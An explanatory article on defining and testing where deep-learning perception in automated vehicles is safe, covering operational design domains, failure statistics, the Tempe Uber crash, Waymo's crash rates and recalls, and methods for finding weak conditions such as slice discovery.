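# Controlled experiments on deep learning perception: finding where it is safe and comparing operating environments

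## What does it mean to know where a learned perception system is safe?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about its surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and two metres to the left. In a road vehicle, the data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Other software uses these statements to predict where each object will go and plan the car's movement. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planning software will not brake for them.

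The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes one such car, an Uber test vehicle involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit with a range of over 100 metres. Its software combined their data, tracked each object, and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

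Developers now commonly build perception systems around deep neural networks, which learn their task from examples. Learning makes them good at recognising things that nobody can define, but also makes it hard to predict where they will fail.

### How a network comes by its rules

A deep neural network processes its input in many stages. Each stage multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next stage. To train a network to detect pedestrians, developers collect images on which people have marked every pedestrian, run the network on them, and compute a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the markings. They then shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many times. The resulting network does well, on average,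 on images like those in the collection.

Engineers check an ordinary safety-critical program against a specification. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that perception has no such specification, because nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one that covers every camera angle and kind of weather. The marked images stand in for the missing specification, but they cover only a sample of cases.

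When the network misses a pedestrian, a programmer cannot find a faulty line of code, because the same few lines run whether the network finds the pedestrian or not. The fault is spread across the network's parameters, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that humans can neither interpret nor formally analyse most of the features those parameters encode. Retraining may fix the failure, but it can also make the network worse on other inputs. For instance, training a network to withstand deliberately deceptive images may lower its performance on normal ones.

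Two networks with equally good test scores can still fail on quite different inputs, a problem that Abrecht and colleagues discuss as "underspecification". The usual loss functions also count every example alike, although mistaking a person for road surface is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Because the inside of a network cannot be inspected, most of the evidence has to come from running it and recording what it does, and that evidence applies only to the conditions in which the network was run.

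### Declared, encountered and shown to be safe

Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain (ODD), a term from road-vehicle standards. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". The definition includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One example in *J3016* is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

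An ODD is the developer's declaration of the conditions a system is designed for, and the developer can write it before anyone has run a test. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a toy example with three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, so a computer can check whether the car is inside its ODD, but this doesn't establish whether the car drives well there.

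BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain (TOD) as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment, and adds that these may include conditions outside the ODD. For example, if a developer excludes snow from the ODD but deploys the system in a city where it snows, snow is still part of the TOD. To be used in calculating risk, a description of the TOD must also include how often conditions occur, such as how much of the driving takes place at night and how much of that night driving is in rain.

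The safe domain is the set of conditions in which someone has shown, with stated confidence, that the probability of failure is below a stated limit. Because it depends on evidence, it can grow with further testing even if the software doesn't change. A condition outside it isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may not have been tested yet.

Even glossary writers mix these up. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), from a European glossary of automated mobility, separates the TOD from the ODD, yet FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), in the same glossary, lists the TOD as a synonym. Assuming that a system is safe throughout its declared domain is a more common mistake and, I think, a more harmful one in any safety argument.

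The 2022 draft of ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* shows how easily two meanings of the operational design domain (ODD) can be confused. Its scope clause defines the ODD as the conditions within which a system "is designed to function", while its introduction defines it as those within which the system "can perform" the driving task safely. The second definition is an empirical claim that needs data, whereas the first only states the design intent.

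The TOD may include conditions outside the ODD, which the car wasn't designed for. The remedy is to keep the car out of those conditions or hand over control. The ODD may also include conditions outside the safe domain, where the developer permits the car to operate without evidence that it is safe. Stricter checks that the car stays within its ODD don't address this second problem.

### A notation for failure

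A condition, s, is one combination of circumstances, such as "night, heavy rain, pedestrian at 50 metres". The sensors turn the condition into data, x = g(s), and the network turns the data into an output, f(x), which here is a list of objects with their classes and positions. The symbols come from Girard-Satabin and colleagues, who use g for a simulator, a program that draws an image from a list of settings. On a real road, g stands for everything between the street and the network's input, including the light, the rain and the lens, and nobody can write it as a formula.

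Why bring in s at all, when the network only ever receives x? Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the reason. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, very few such grids show anything sensible, and nobody can define the set of those that contain a pedestrian. A promise about "all images with pedestrians" therefore has no clear content. People can describe conditions, though, and an experimenter can set many of them on purpose. (Whether human descriptions draw the lines where a network's performance changes is a separate matter.)

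Suppose the perception system must report every pedestrian within 50 metres of the car, as a pedestrian, with a position error of at most 1 metre. A run fails if the system misses a pedestrian or places her 1.4 metres from where she stands. The 50-metre range allows time to react and brake. The NTSB calculated that the Tempe car, travelling at 44 mph, needed 2.1 seconds to stop under the hardest braking the road surface allowed. The car would cover about 21 metres in that time, which leaves some 29 metres, or a second and a half, before the brakes must reach full force.

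The same condition s can produce a success on one run and a failure on the next, because s doesn't specify details such as the pedestrian's coat, her posture, or where the raindrops sit on the lens. Each condition therefore has a failure probability, p(s), which is the chance that f(x) violates the requirement when the condition is s. The safe domain is the set of conditions for which the upper confidence limit on p(s) is below the permitted limit. This upper confidence limit is the highest value of p(s) still compatible with the test results at the chosen confidence.

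How often each condition occurs in a given environment is the exposure distribution, P(s). Multiplying and adding over all conditions gives the overall failure rate:

R = Σ P(s) p(s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network serves two towns and that only four conditions matter.

| Condition | p(s) | P(s), town A | P(s), town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.1% | 70% | 45% |
| Day, rain | 0.5% | 10% | 15% |
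| Night, dry | 2% | 18% | 25% |
| Night, rain | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| **Overall rate R** | | **0.68%** | **2.12%** |

The same network has three times the failure rate in town B as in town A. With a permitted limit of 1%, town A looks acceptable on its overall rate, but both night conditions exceed the limit there too. A pedestrian who crosses on a wet night in town A faces a 10% failure rate, whatever the average. R also counts all failures equally, whereas Abrecht and colleagues point out that safety engineers define risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Under that definition, a rare condition with deadly consequences can matter as much as a frequent one with mild consequences.

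### Chance and ignorance

The table gives the values of p(s), but in practice a tester has to estimate them, and two kinds of uncertainty make this difficult. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation. Even a tester who knew that p(s) was exactly 4% could not tell whether the next run would fail. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, here about whether p(s) is 1%, 4% or 9%.

More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty. If 4 runs out of 100 fail, the estimated failure rate is 4%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If 400 out of 10,000 fail, the estimate is the same, but the standard error is only about 0.2 points. The extra runs don't change the chance that the next one fails. To lower that chance, developers have to change the system, by adding a sensor or retraining the network, or keep it out of the tested condition.

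The arithmetic assumes independent runs that sample the condition fairly. Ten thousand frames of one pedestrian in one coat amount to far fewer than ten thousand such runs. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on how finely the tester describes s. If s omits clothing, dark coats are part of the chance variation, but the tester can measure their effect once s includes clothing. More runs in the listed conditions, however many, cannot remove ignorance about a condition that nobody has listed.

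Abrecht and colleagues apply the same two terms to a single prediction by the network, where aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and epistemic uncertainty from the model. Many networks attach a confidence score to each object, but Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading the common "softmax" score as a probability of being correct, because it divides the total among a fixed list of classes and the open road contains things that are not on the list. A high score on a wet night cannot replace an estimate of p(s).

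### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., the Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had restricted testing in the area to mapped routes on urban and rural roads other than highways, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it had not restricted lighting conditions. By those limits, the crash happened inside the declared ODD.

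The sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 107 metres. NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and left lane |
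| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. From then until the impact, the system violated the requirement above because it never reported a pedestrian. Under a looser requirement, that it report an object of some kind, much of the same sequence would have counted as a success, so what p(s) measures depends on how the requirement is worded.

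Misclassification contributed to the crash through rules that engineers had written. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past movement. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. When it did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. Engineers can find and correct faults in such rules, as Uber did after the crash, but unstable labels are harder to fix. The case is good evidence about a perception system but weaker evidence about deep networks in particular, because the NTSB mentions machine learning only in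 describing how automated driving develops in general.

NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road while her phone streamed a television show, not the perception system. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that count doesn't give the probability of failure when a person pushes a bicycle across the road at night.

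Two later tests came closer to answering the question by re-creating the condition. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a motorised dummy with a bicycle across a closed course in front of a standard Volvo of the same model, with the factory emergency braking that Uber had switched off in its own car. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and braked in time. That simulation covered a single reconstructed encounter, and the developer ran it on software it had revised after the crash, so the value of p(s) for that condition remains largely unknown.

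## Why do miles driven not settle the question?

A long record without failures can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass 1,000 trials in a row about 37% of the time, so 1,000 trials without a failure hardly rule out that rate.

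A tester who wants to show, with confidence C, that the failure rate is below p needs so many clean trials that a system with a rate of p or more would seldom get through them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). When p is small, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, so a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, the total for p = 0.001 rises to about 4,700.

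In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. The distance needed depends on the goal, and *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) gives a range from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles.

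The argument is now ten years old, and one fleet has driven about as many miles as it required. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It drives millions more each week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million by now.

Waymo hasn't necessarily met RAND's test, which allows no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

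### What the average leaves out

Even a fleet that passed RAND's test would have shown only that its average failure rate is acceptable. A mileage record estimates the overall rate R, which can be low even when p(s) is high in a rare condition. In the invented town A, wet nights make up 2% of encounters with pedestrians. If a car there completes 2,995 encounters without a failure, its overall failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But only about 60 of those encounters took place on wet nights, and by the same formula, 60 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate on wet nights is below 4.9%.

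Rarer conditions are even more likely to be missed. A condition that makes up one encounter in 10,000 has a 74% chance of never occurring in 2,995 encounters. Even if the system fails every time the condition occurs, those failures add only 0.01 percentage points to R, a tenth of the permitted 0.1%.

More driving provides evidence only about the conditions it includes. About a third of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, and Waymo notes that the cities in its figures have no appreciable snowfall, so those miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Driving through the same junction a thousand times also provides little evidence about other junctions.

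The formula also assumes that p stays the same across trials, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks. The fleet then drives 24 million miles on each version, less than a tenth of RAND's figure. Restarting the count after every release would be too strict, since successive versions probably have a lot in common, but the old miles can't count in full because retraining can also make the software worse.

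Waymo pools the miles driven by all its releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, and that safety researchers commonly pool data even across different manufacturers' products. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far. Whether the next release is safe is a separate question, which Waymo says it answers by evaluating each new version before deployment.

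### The approval trap and a way out

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes an "approval trap", in which a developer builds the car first, treats it as a black box, and then discovers that showing the car is reasonably safe through road testing alone would take a large fleet and many years. The paper presents the safety framework behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. To avoid the trap, BMW measured the parts of the system, partly through designed experiments, and calculated the risk of the whole from those measurements.

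A simplified example in the paper shows how much testing this can save. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect the person, so one sensor's mistake alone cannot make the car miss a pedestrian or brake when nobody is there. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one pedestrian and the third misses two.

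BMW's estimate for a sensor with k misses in n encounters is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so that a sensor with a clean record doesn't get a failure probability of zero. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian, and if the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. The last term corrects for cases in which all three sensors miss, which the first three terms count three times over. A tester who saw only whether the car stopped would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, so knowing the design cuts the testing by a factor of about 100. These are best estimates, however. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.000011, the black-box tester would need more than 270,000 clean stops.

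The whole saving depends on the sensors being independent. Werling and colleagues assume this "in this first analysis" because the sensors work on different physical principles, and their framework examines dependence in a separate step. Different principles help, but spray from a wet road, for example, can impair more than one sensor at once.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one encounter in 100 takes place in dense spray, and that each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians there and none elsewhere. Each sensor then has an overall miss rate of 0.1%, close to the rates in BMW's example. Multiplying the overall rates as if the sensors were independent gives a failure rate of 3 in a million for the car. The true rate is 280 in a million, more than 90 times higher, because all the misses happen in spray. The sensors still fail independently of each other within the spray, so the underestimate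 comes entirely from averaging the miss rates over all conditions before multiplying them.

A tester could easily overlook that two sensors sometimes miss the same pedestrian in spray. In 1,000 ordinary encounters, of which only about ten are in spray, there is a 76% chance that this never happens. If the tester deliberately does 100 runs in spray, the chance of seeing it at least once is 94%.

The sensors' misses could overlap even more. If the third sensor in BMW's example misses every pedestrian that either of the other two misses, and those two never miss the same pedestrian, the car's failure rate is 3/1002, or 0.3%. This is about 270 times the original estimate, although no sensor has become worse.

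### Crashes per million miles

Estimates built up from components cover only the failures that engineers thought to include. Crash records show whether people get hurt when the whole car drives in real weather among real drivers. They are therefore the only direct evidence of how much harm a deployed system does, and for Waymo that evidence is good.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. The researchers used crash reports that automated-driving companies had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from 2021 to 2024. Companies report far smaller incidents than people do, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes passed that test, according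 to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of those that passed, over about 50 million miles.

Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's rate is based on a modest sample of 64 crashes, but its 95% range is fairly narrow, at about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, although the overall difference varied a lot between cities.

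Waymo's own comparison covers more driving and counts different events. Its crash data come from the same federal reports, and its human benchmark comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights that benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Through June 2026 |
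| Crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to police | Those with any reported injury |
| Waymo, per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The two human rates are close, although one includes crashes without injuries and the other doesn't. Waymo's weighting towards busier districts and its correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police probably explain part of this. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal, but even without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% below the human one.

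Another limit is that Waymo drove no freeways during the IIHS study period, while freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82% less frequent than the human benchmark. That answers most of the objection about empty cars. But Waymo's benchmark can't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

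All these rates describe the whole car in traffic, and perception is only one part of the car. A car can misjudge an object and still stop in time, or perceive everything correctly and be hit from behind. The pedestrian figure is probably the closest to a measure of perception. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where its human benchmark predicts 93. This is strong evidence that its cars, as complete systems, are good at avoiding people on the streets they use, but it doesn't measure how likely their perception is to fail when there is a pedestrian on a wet night.

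### Flooded lanes and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The floodwater carried it into a creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Perception seems to have worked, and the fault lay in how the car responded.

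Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles. While it worked on a permanent repair, it narrowed their ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to limit where and when they could drive.

A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service there, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before any flash-flood advisory. If the new limits relied on such warnings, a sudden storm could put a car outside its permitted conditions before anyone knew. The two events probably didn't affect Waymo's injury rate, because both cars were empty and San Antonio isn't among the five areas Waymo's crash figures cover.

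The second recall concerned freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software of 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

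These failures came in clusters because the cars run the same software and met the same closures. This is another reason to be careful with the zero-failure formula, which treats every mile as a separate trial. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its favourable average covers only surface streets and provides no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, three of them after Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November. These counts come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on Waymo's later filing. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways,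 and Waymo issued a new recall. Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, so an injury rate would not reflect them even if it included freeways.

Waymo issued another recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo has linked only this collision to the fault. One collision in 271.3 million miles adds about 0.004 to the collision rate per million miles.

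## Which conditions should be varied, and how are unlisted ones found?

A test programme would have included the hidden police officer in Waymo's junction collision only if someone had thought to vary both who controls a junction and what blocks the view of them. A factor is a property that experimenters vary, and its levels are the values they set it to. Experimenters have to choose the factors before they measure anything, and a factor that nobody lists either stays fixed or varies by accident.

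### Drawing up the list

A standard taxonomy is a convenient place to start. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sorts operating conditions into three classes. Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the surroundings, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car. Each class has further subdivisions. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which includes its surface, edges and lane markings.

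ISO wrote the taxonomy to help developers declare an ODD, and it gives all the attributes equal importance. To find out whether lane width or low sun is more likely to make a camera miss a pedestrian, an experimenter has to look at the physics of each sensor. A low sun can saturate a camera's pixels. Raindrops reflect part of a lidar pulse before it reaches the pedestrian, and the strong radar echo from a parked car can mask the echo from a person beside it. These effects are reasons to vary sun angle, rain and the pedestrian's distance from the nearest vehicle.

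Other conditions to vary come from past failures. The Tempe crash suggests testing with people who push bicycles across the road away from crosswalks, and Waymo's recalls suggest testing with floodwater, traffic cones and closure signs.

Engineers can also ask a language model to suggest conditions. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for hazards in detecting city pedestrians, then reviewed the answers and kept six: low light, pedestrians close to vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. He dropped a seventh, pedestrians at crosswalks, because he couldn't reliably identify it from the available image data. An experienced engineer would probably have named all of these, but the method is meant to keep engineers from forgetting one.

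Such lists soon become too long to test in full. Ten factors with four levels each give more than a million combinations, so Werling and colleagues include a statistical screening step to find the factors that matter.

### From "rain" to a number

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute in an ODD. Rain needs one because definitions of "light" vary. ISO's example of light rain is less than 2.5 mm per hour, while the scale that iHydro Sarawak (2026) publishes for the Malaysian state counts up to 10 mm in an hour as light. A car approved for "light rain" could therefore face four times as much rain in Sarawak as ISO's example allows.

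The averaging period for rainfall also matters. IEC (2024), the standards body for electrical equipment, treats the instantaneous rainfall rate and the rate over a clock hour as separate quantities, along with drop size and fall speed. If 10 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and then stops, the hourly total is 10 mm, but a camera in that shower has to work in rain falling at 60 mm per hour.

A usable factor might therefore be "rain rate at the test site, averaged over one minute, in mm per hour", with levels of 0, 2, 10 and 50. Spray, drops on the lens and water on the road need their own factors because they can persist after the rain stops. Duration may also need one, since ISO allows an ODD to include, for example, up to two minutes of heavy rain.

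*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) says that engineers need a unit, boundary values, a way to measure the true value and a source of statistics for each such factor. They need the statistics for the exposure distribution P(s). Hourly weather records can be too coarse for this, since they would not show how often it rains at 50 mm per hour for a single minute.

A triggering condition is safety engineers' term for a circumstance that activates a weakness in the system. To test whether rain is one, a tester can compare performance at each level of rain with performance in dry weather and look for the level at which it drops, as *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes.

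The list of conditions can be incomplete even when each one is measured carefully. According to ASAM's *OpenODD*, a proposed machine-readable format for ODDs, a developer can mark every attribute in a taxonomy as inside or outside the ODD, but the taxonomy itself can never be exhaustive.

### The objection to human categories

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) go further and argue that a list of conditions described in human terms is the wrong basis for testing a neural network.

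A list of operating conditions works for some machines. Engineers can build a component for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor shows when it leaves that range. The operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers do, and can notice when the machine is outside the conditions they planned for. A neural network has no such understanding. It takes in an array of numbers, and its output depends on patterns in them that may not match human categories such as fog, rain or road type. Yet developers use the human list to decide what data to collect, what to test and what to monitor in operation. If a weakness doesn't fit the list's categories, they can miss it at all three stages.

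In Ryan and McDermid's example, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. A developer could add murals to the list, but Ryan and McDermid expect longer lists, more edge cases and more training data to fill only a few more gaps. They also fear that the extra work would create false confidence.

Their evidence is thin, since they cite only the mural and the Tempe crash, and rules written by engineers also played a large part in the crash. But their reasoning is sound, and Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch accept much of it. The Bosch group distinguishes the distribution of pixels from a domain that people describe by weather and road features, and considers it practically impossible to determine every relevant property.

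The objection applies more strongly to controlled experiments than to road data, because the experimenter decides what is in the background. Suppose a tester estimates p(s) for "day, dry" on randomly chosen city streets. Murals then appear about as often as they do in the city, so the estimate includes the failures they cause, even though nobody listed murals. A test on a track with blank walls would miss those failures. Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied real situations so that the data include details nobody specified.

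Ryan and McDermid propose that developers use the human description to design the system, then test the trained network to find the domain in which it works. Where the two differ, engineers would first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if the gap is dangerous and no better remedy exists. During operation, they would monitor for the network's own limits, without assuming that fog is hard for a network because it is hard for people. Each retraining could shift those limits and force engineers to redo part of the safety analysis.

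The difficult step is translating the network's internal patterns into something a safety engineer can use. Ryan and McDermid say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

### Looking for patterns in the failures

The most developed attempt to find unlisted conditions is slice discovery. A slice is a subset of the test data whose members share a property, such as pedestrians in dark clothing. Slice discovery looks for slices in which the network fails much more often than average.

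*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one version in five steps. The tester runs the network on a set of images and records its mistakes. A second network, trained to match images with text, turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The tester subtracts the average embedding of the object's class, so the remainder reflects the surroundings more than the object. An algorithm compresses these remainders and clusters them. Finally, a generative model writes a five-word description of a collage of images from each cluster.

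The clusters group images that the second network represents similarly, but the tested network may represent those images differently. Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2022) is closer to Ryan and McDermid's idea because it clusters values from the tested network's final layers. But it doesn't describe the clusters, so people have to work out what the images in each one share.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard that is. The researchers tested an image classifier on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and it failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of them. The photographs had labels for 40 attributes, so the researchers could work out the true weak slices. The weakest was women in hats, with a failure rate of 69%. Spotlight's top cluster had a failure rate of 92%, but of all the images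 in that cluster or the women-in-hats slice, only 32% were in both. DOMINO, another method from 2022, put 64% of all failures into one cluster, which is too broad to suggest a cause.

Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore start from a list of attributes. CLIP, an image-and-text network, labels each pedestrian by attributes such as age and clothing colour, and an algorithm searches all single attributes and pairs for high failure rates. CLIP makes mistakes, so the researchers check 60 examples per attribute by hand and correct for the errors.

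A small invented case shows how the correction works. Suppose the labels "dark clothing" and "other clothing" are each right 80% of the time, and the network misses 30% of pedestrians with the first label and 10% of those with the second. If a is the true miss rate for dark clothing and b the rate for other clothing, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 30% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 10%

which gives a = 37% and b = 3%. The labelling errors had hidden part of the weakness. The calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the network's misses, and the researchers found that this isn't always so.

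They applied the method to three published networks, after removing pedestrians who appear very small in the image.

| Dataset | Average failure rate | Failure rate in worst slice | Share of pedestrians in that slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (road) | 5.7% | 22.1% | 14.2% |
| Cityscapes (road) | 1.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| RailSem19 (rail) | 54% to 64% | 100% | 8.1% |

On the two road datasets, the weak slices repeatedly involved occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. On the rail dataset they involved age, but that result is shaky because the published figures imply two different averages and CLIP's label "young" was correct only 42% of the time.

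Some slices will also look weak only by chance. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 162 possible slices of one or two attributes, and if a tester checks each at the 5% level, about eight will look weak even if none are. A real weakness can be attributed to the wrong attribute, for instance if people in dark clothes appear mostly in night scenes. It is best to treat a weak slice as a hypothesis, which an experimenter can test in this example by varying the clothing while keeping the light the same.

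*GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, proposes explanations for a detector's failures and then checks them statistically. Some explanations involve an object's context or its relation to other objects. Clusters and fixed attributes often miss these failures.

### Searching for new failures

Slice discovery sorts failures that are already in a test set, whereas a failure search tries to produce new ones. The tester starts a simulator with some condition and scores how close the network comes to failing, for example by the distance at which it first detects a pedestrian. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the settings to shorten that distance. *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post from Foretellix, which sells testing software, recommends such methods where risk changes mostly smoothly with the settings. PromptAttack (2023) uses an image generator to look for combinations of listed attributes that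 a network misclassifies.

Because a search runs more tests in conditions likely to cause failures, the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each result by the condition's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the test. If spray makes up 1% of encounters but half of the test runs, a failure in spray counts as 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth of a failure.

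Hüger gave each of 1,000 recorded frames a risk score based on which of his six conditions it seemed to contain, and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5% had a listed condition and at least one pedestrian that a compact detection network missed, compared with 34.0% of 200 frames picked at random.

This result is much weaker than it looks, because only frames with a listed condition could count and 634 of the 1,000 had none. A random sample could hardly have scored above 37%. The detector missed 95.5% of all pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the selected ones, so by that measure the selected frames were easier. One likely reason is that Hüger derived several conditions from the detector's output. If the detector found nobody in a frame, that frame could not count as crowded, however many people were there. The selection included both night frames in the pool,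 but two frames are too few to measure anything about night driving.

### Surprises on the road

Cars in daily use encounter conditions that nobody listed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to identify such conditions for lidar. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the known conditions affect the sensor's performance, and estimate its probabilities from driving data. A hypothesis test then picks out scenes that would be very unlikely if the diagram were right.

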